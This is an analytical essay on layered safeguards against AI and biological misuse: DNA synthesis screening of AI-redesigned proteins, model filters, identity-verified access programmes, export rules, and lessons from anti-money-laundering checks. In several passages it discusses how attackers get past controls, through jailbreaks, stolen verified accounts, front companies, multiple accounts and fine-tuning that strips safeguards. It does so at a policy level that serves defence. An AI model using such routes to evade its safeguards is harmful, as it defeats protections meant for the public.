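Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats. AI protein design tools can weaken this method because they can rewrite a protein's sequence in ways intended to preserve its shape, and perhaps its function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how well the software detected these rewritten sequences.

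According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, researchers used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through four screening tools. Thousands got past the tools, according to Microsoft's summary of the study. The researchers then worked with the developers to update the tools. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the variants the researchers considered most dangerous.

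The variants behind the 3% figure existed only on a computer, and nobody knows how many would have worked as proteins, so the figure does not mean that 3% of attacks would succeed. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a sequence enough for updated software to miss it while still producing a working protein.

In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the updated software could recognise these variants from fragments alone. Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers concluded that updated tools are effective against the AI design tools now in wide use. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software and so have an interest in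 that conclusion, but they also published their products' weaknesses. The team withheld the detailed data as potentially hazardous, and other researchers must apply for access.

Software that looks for similarity to known proteins would fail if AI could design working proteins that barely resembled any of them. Screening would then need tools that predict what a protein does. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, whose effects are easier to predict than those of a whole pathogen. Wittmann and colleagues say that no such tool is ready for use. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, a paper on SecureDNA, predicts that screening will keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that protein design will gradually weaken it. As sequences become less informative, suppliers will have to depend more on what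 they know about the customer.

### Why an order is easier to check than a chat

A DNA supplier has time to investigate an order. The customer already expects to wait for the molecule to be made and shipped, so an extra day for review does little harm, and the supplier can hold the order and phone the laboratory. A programmer using Claude expects an answer in seconds, so AI companies have to let software make nearly all the decisions.

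The number of reviewers needed depends on how many cases are flagged as well as how long each takes to review. If a supplier gets 10,000 orders a day, its software flags 1% of them, and an expert needs 20 minutes for each flagged order, four or five people could do the reviews. The hypothetical filter in the discussion of Fable 5 blocked about 50,000 of a million requests. If all the blocked requests arrived in one day and took 20 minutes each to review, the company would need more than 2,000 reviewers.

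An order also gives the supplier better evidence than an AI developer gets from a question about growing a virus, since the answer may never lead to anything. The order specifies exactly which molecule the customer wants, and it requires payment and a delivery address, which are harder for an attacker to hide than an internet connection. Someone who fails to jailbreak a model can rephrase the request a minute later, but each rejected DNA order delays the attacker and may lead to a call from the FBI.

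These advantages depend on suppliers using them. The fictitious organisation had a delivery address too, and 36 suppliers shipped to it. Checking that a parcel can reach an address is much easier than checking that a legitimate laboratory is there. AI companies that want to verify life scientists face the same task, so the two industries could share some of the work.

Screening also covers only one route to a biological weapon. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whose comments 王 relays, points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch. She considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

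### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier can review the order or hold the shipment. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The November policy goes further and requires a machine to reject any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is a form of structured access, because the customer owns the machine but needs permission for each use. The EU's proposal would also require built-in screening.

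The American requirement applies only to new machines. Many older ones are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. An old machine is somewhat like an open-weight model, since its maker has little control over how the owner uses it. But unlike a model, it needs a steady supply of chemicals. Church's 2004 proposal would have licensed these chemicals as well as the machines, and a similar rule could cover the machines that the November policy leaves out.

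## How much protection the controls give together

A second control adds much protection only if it stops attackers who got past the first. DNA suppliers, for example, check both the ordered sequence and the buyer, but in one test 36 of 38 suppliers shipped to an organisation that did not exist.

### The eight cases compared

| Case | What the control checks | Who decides | Evidence of effect | Who bears the cost |
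|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on Claude Fable 5 | The request | Anthropic | No universal jailbreak in tests before launch; no public count of attacks prevented | Programmers, security specialists and biologists with harmless requests |
| Access programmes for security work | The person or organisation | OpenAI and Anthropic, with the US government for Anthropic's top tier | Approved users get far more help; no figures on attackers refused or admitted | Applicants, especially small firms and foreign defenders |
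| June 2026 export order | Nationality | Commerce Department | No known attack prevented; Anthropic added one filter | Every customer for 18 days, some foreign defenders for longer |
| Executive Order 14409 | The model, its safeguards and its first customers | Federal agencies, with developers' agreement | Unpublished | OpenAI, and customers who waited for GPT-5.6 |
| Regional and ownership bans on Claude | Location and ownership | Anthropic | Distillers evaded the bans with thousands of accounts | Honest firms with Chinese owners, civilian scientists |
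| Checks on rented computing power | The amount of computing and the customer's home country | Commerce Department | Too early to tell | Data centres abroad and their customers |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Where model weights go | Commerce Department | None, because the department withdrew the rule before enforcing it | Few so far; it would have hit firms in countries such as Poland |
| DNA screening | The product and the buyer | Suppliers, and the government for research it funds | Good results for updated software, very poor ones for the 38 suppliers | Suppliers, and researchers whose orders they hold |

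Filters and sequence checks have the best evidence, because testers can attack them and count how many attacks succeed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a similar test of its identity checks. They could run one by paying people to apply under false names, much as the testers did with the DNA suppliers. The government's controls have the least evidence, partly because officials withheld their results and partly because two of the rules have operated little or not at all.

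The party that chose a control seldom bore most of the burden. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Anderljung and Hazell warned that restricting what AI can do may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They consider restrictions justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a way to target the dangerous ability. DNA screening meets these conditions best, since most DNA orders match nothing dangerous and a day's delay does little harm. The June order met them least well because it cut off every customer over a technique whose known results much weaker models could reproduce.

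### Published designs for joining the controls

Several researchers have proposed combining a filter and an identity check into one system. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the most detailed design. Suppose someone asks which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so does someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. The filter first assigns the model's answer to a category, such as high-risk virology. The system then checks whether the user has the credential for that category. A government-issued ID might be enough for moderate risks, while the highest might require a biosafety certificate. A user without the credential gets a refusal that explains how to obtain access. If the category is uncertain, the system can let the model write the answer, then log it and run an extra safety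 review before the user sees it.

Refusing these ambiguous questions by default would also make it harder to split a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces, because an attacker would need a credential for the pieces too. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that a basic identity check costs less than $2 per user. Both figures estimate the burden on users, not how many attackers the system would stop.

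Wybitul argues that developers could let users verify themselves for requests that are now refused, without reducing safety, provided the check deters the "overwhelming majority" of adversaries. This assumes that credentials are hard to fake and are used only by the people who earned them. It also assumes that the few adversaries who get through are unimportant, which is a mistake if they are the most dangerous ones. Wybitul describes the paper as a high-level proposal and reports no trial. In the most ambitious version, the model's virology knowledge would be kept in a separate module that runs only for authorised users. An attacker whose jailbreak kept the module switched off to avoid detection would not get the knowledge either, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

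In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine refusals and filters with identity checks, mandatory government testing and legal liability. Developers would keep safeguards on new anonymous accounts but could remove them for business customers and verified researchers. They could also suspend users caught attempting a jailbreak until they passed the identity check again. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer liability to licensing because good safeguards change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

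Hendrycks and colleagues compare their approach to slices of Swiss cheese, with each layer of defence covering the holes in the others. They cite evidence that refusals, filters and similar technical safeguards have together resisted tens of thousands of attempts, but they don't test how much identity checks, government testing or liability would add. Much of the design depends on know-your-customer information, and they list validating it among the hard, open-ended problems. Removing safeguards for business customers also looks risky, because criminals have used a company's stolen API key to attack other organisations.

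In the Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues make a more careful version of the same assumption. They recommend combining ways of detecting misuse because these have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", meaning that one often catches what another misses. For example, a human reviewer is slow but may notice a trick that fools every language model. They add that existing research on such combinations had not quantified the benefit. Their remark concerns filters, probes and reviewers, so it is even weaker evidence about combining a filter with a customer identity check. They also recommend testing every route to a dangerous ability, including services that let customers retrain a model, since even harmless-looking training data can remove safeguards.

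A fourth design would have regulators or an independent standards body decide who may use which systems. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers. Anyone could use the weakest systems anonymously and download their weights. The middle tier would require registration and, for stronger systems, identity checks and monitoring. Systems at or near the frontier would go only to vetted organisations, with complete records and no public weights.

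The regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure where people use it, and a combination of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest of the four scores sets the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A high capability score is enough to put a system in the top tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful hacking model into the open tier by calling it a teaching tool. Applied strictly, the rule would also take the best general models away from ordinary customers, including versions with good filters. Toh and Jain describe their curves of access against capability as illustrative and report no trial. Their design depends on regulators being able to measure dangerous abilities, agree on a tolerable level of risk and coordinate across borders. Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish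 theirs anyway.

### What three controls stop

How much protection extra layers add depends on who is trying to get past them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 would-be attackers face three controls, perhaps an identity check, a filter and a check on rented computing power. Of these attackers, 9,500 are casual and 500 are well funded. Each control lets through 10% of the casual attackers and 70% of the well-funded ones.

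The average attacker has a 13% chance of passing one control, since 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 70% = 13%. Someone who multiplied this average by itself three times would expect 0.2% of attackers, or about 22 people, to pass all three. The true figure is eight times higher:

| | Casual attackers left | Well-funded attackers left | Share of arrivals the control stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9,500 | 500 | |
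| After the first control | 950 | 350 | 87% |
| After the second | 95 | 245 | 74% |
| After the third | About 10 | About 172 | 47% |

About 181 people, or 1.8% of the total, get through, and about 95% of them are well funded. The third control is as good as the first, but it faces people who are much harder to stop because the first two have removed nearly all the casual attackers. A developer that tested each control on a typical mix of attackers and multiplied the results would badly overestimate the protection.

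In this example, three controls still stop all but about 10 of the 9,500 casual attackers. But if each well-funded attacker does ten times as much damage as a casual one, the controls stop 98% of the attackers and prevent only 88% of the damage.

Controls fail together mainly because the same resources defeat all of them. An intelligence service can set up a front company, hire people who are good at jailbreaks and rent chips in a third country. One success can also defeat several controls at once, as when a thief takes over a verified account and gets its looser filter as well. Controls run by different companies may also rely on the same evidence, so registration papers that hide a firm's real owner can fool a cloud company, an AI developer and a chip exporter. The example leaves out these last two problems because it assumes that each attacker's chances at one control don't depend on the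 result at another, so the real figure could be worse.

The example also assumes that an attacker has to pass every control. In the access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, passing the identity check loosens the filter, so an attacker can either jailbreak the strict filter or obtain a verified account. Suppose each route lets in the same shares as before and approval switches the filter off completely. Then 91% of well-funded attackers and 19% of casual ones would succeed by at least one route, compared with 49% and 1% if they had to defeat both controls. Real approval is more limited, because the developers keep some bans in place and monitor approved accounts. But it still gives attackers a second route, so the developer has to compensate by using a stricter filter for everyone else or watching approved customers more closely.

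A control that well-funded attackers find difficult would help more. Suppose the developer replaces the third control with one aimed at large operations, such as searching for accounts that share payment cards and act together. The new control lets through 70% of casual attackers but only 30% of well-funded ones. Its average pass rate on its own is 68%, much worse than that of the control it replaced. But the number of attackers who get through all three controls falls from 181 to about 140, and only about 74 of those are well funded.

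Whether 1.8% is good enough depends on the harm, and AI companies have mostly not said how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from practice, and some companies may have improved their policies since. But without a stated limit, a company can describe almost any combination of controls as adequate.

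### What banks' checks have achieved

Banking is the best place to look for long-term evidence. American banks have had to keep records and report large cash transactions since 1970, and Congress added broader duties to check customers after the September 2001 attacks.

The harshest estimate, from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what authorities recover. According to the underlying figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

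Other estimates are somewhat higher but still tiny. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, cite figures of 0.2% from the United Nations and 1.1% from Europol. They object to measuring success by seizures, because a system that deterred criminals would also seize very little. The estimates of total criminal money are weak too. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, calls such global totals "facts by repetition" and argues that eliminating serious crime is too severe a test for any policy.

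These are good reasons not to rely on the 0.1% figure, but they don't show that the rules work. Levi also finds no basis for concluding that the rules have substantially reduced any type of crime. Judge and Kashyap are confident that the system deters some crime, though their strongest evidence is about investigations. In a government survey of more than 5,000 staff at six American agencies, 72% said they had used banks' reports in existing investigations. ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026) reports the tax agency's claim that its investigators used such filings in nearly every financial crime case.

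Investigators don't need most of the reports they receive, however. GAO, Congress's auditor, counted roughly 167 million reports of large cash transactions in the ten years to 2023. Law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4% of them through the main government portal, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The Cato Institute, a critic of the system, puts the total for all types of report at more than 28.7 million in fiscal 2025 in *The Bank Secrecy Act Isn’t Working* (2026), and complains that the government has not released the data outsiders need to judge the system. The figures show that banks' reports help investigators find and prosecute criminals, but are weak evidence that the checks keep criminals out.

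Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) examined that second question directly in *Banking bad?*. They set up shell companies, some with signs of corruption or terrorist financing and others that looked harmless, and emailed banks around the world to ask for accounts. The banks treated the risky and harmless companies almost the same in whether they replied, offered an account or identified the owner.

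ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes an earlier version, which used 12 companies and approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 firms that set up companies. Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals, but banks tended to accept or refuse risky customers outright when they should have investigated further. About a third of those that asked for documents didn't specify that the documents had to identify the company's real owner.

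Later checks might have caught some of the risky companies, since an account offered by email still has to be opened. Even so, this is the most worrying result for AI developers, because a check that treats risky and harmless applicants alike burdens honest people as much as a good check would, but doesn't help the company decide whom to trust.

Well-organised criminals also adapt. *The effect of anti-money laundering policies* (Gerbrands, Unger and colleagues, 2022) found that laundering networks used more foreigners and more corporate structures after the European Union announced stricter rules in 2015. The networks may have had other reasons to change, but the pattern fits the three-control example. Stricter rules make laundering more complicated, which hinders amateurs more than networks that can hire people abroad.

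### Costs and excluded customers

Judge and Kashyap cite an industry survey that put the worldwide cost of complying with financial crime rules at $274 billion in 2022. RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020) says that 11 American institutions spent an average of 29% of their compliance budgets on verifying customers' identities and another 28% on reporting. Smaller banks bear a higher burden, which suggests that small AI companies might struggle to pay for the kind of programme OpenAI and Anthropic can afford.

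Banks "de-risk" by dropping whole groups of customers that they consider too risky or too expensive to check. Levi reports that banks have closed accounts belonging to individuals, businesses and charities, and that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank recognise the problem. When an international body lists a country as a weak performer, banks and businesses there can find it harder and more expensive to deal with banks abroad.

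Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between stopping dirty money, protecting civil liberties and giving everyone access to banking. They think the present system is so inefficient that it could do better on one of these goals without doing worse on the others. AI developers are in a similar position. For example, they could fix faulty passport checks, which would reduce unfair refusals without admitting more attackers. Whether to refuse everyone in a country whose government can compel local firms is a harder choice, because admitting them would increase the risk.

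### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Reports to the authorities are less useful against AI misuse than against money laundering. If a bank notices suspicious transfers after a month, the police may still be able to freeze the funds, but nobody can take back an answer that a model has given. Reports can still help catch a fraudster or hacker who keeps working, but for a biological weapon, the checks have to work before anyone succeeds.

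A launderer also usually wants to spend the money in the legal economy, so they have a reason to return to banks or businesses that the rules cover. An attacker may need a model for only a few days and can use an open-weight model with no checks at all. Judge and Kashyap argue that criminals move to the weakest point in a system and that fixing it should bring the largest gains. Bank regulators can try to fix it by extending the rules to casinos or cryptocurrency exchanges, but no AI developer can block access to open-weight models.

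In other respects AI companies have an advantage over banks. A bank sees an amount and two names and has to guess what the payment is for. An AI developer can often read the whole request, follow the work step by step and stop it partway. Only a few companies offer the strongest models, so a supervisor could examine all of those companies much more easily than thousands of banks. AI companies should therefore be able to recognise misuse by their customers better than banks do, provided they keep enough data and someone acts on it.

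Banks, however, work under a legal duty, and government examiners check whether they meet it. According to RegReport, examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018. The access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic rest mostly on the companies' own rules, and nobody publishes a comparable failure rate. Banks also get limited help from the state in identifying a company's owners. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that an American rule exempted more than 99% of the entities that previously had to tell the government who their real owners were. An AI developer that wants to identify the owner of an American front company will have to do most of the work itself.

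The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash to regulators has not changed since 1972, so inflation has made the banking rule cover more and more ordinary transactions. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been $72,880 in 2023. RegReport cites an estimate that this adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year. In contrast, a fixed limit on computing power tends to cover less over time, as AI training becomes more efficient.

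Some AI checks should also be temporary. BlueDot, which publishes introductions to AI safety, suggests making a capability more widely available once society has adapted to it. Banking is a discouraging precedent, since Judge and Kashyap describe its rules as expanding almost continuously for half a century. A developer could avoid this pattern by giving each new restriction an expiry date and renewing the restriction only if tests show that the model still gives attackers help they cannot get elsewhere.
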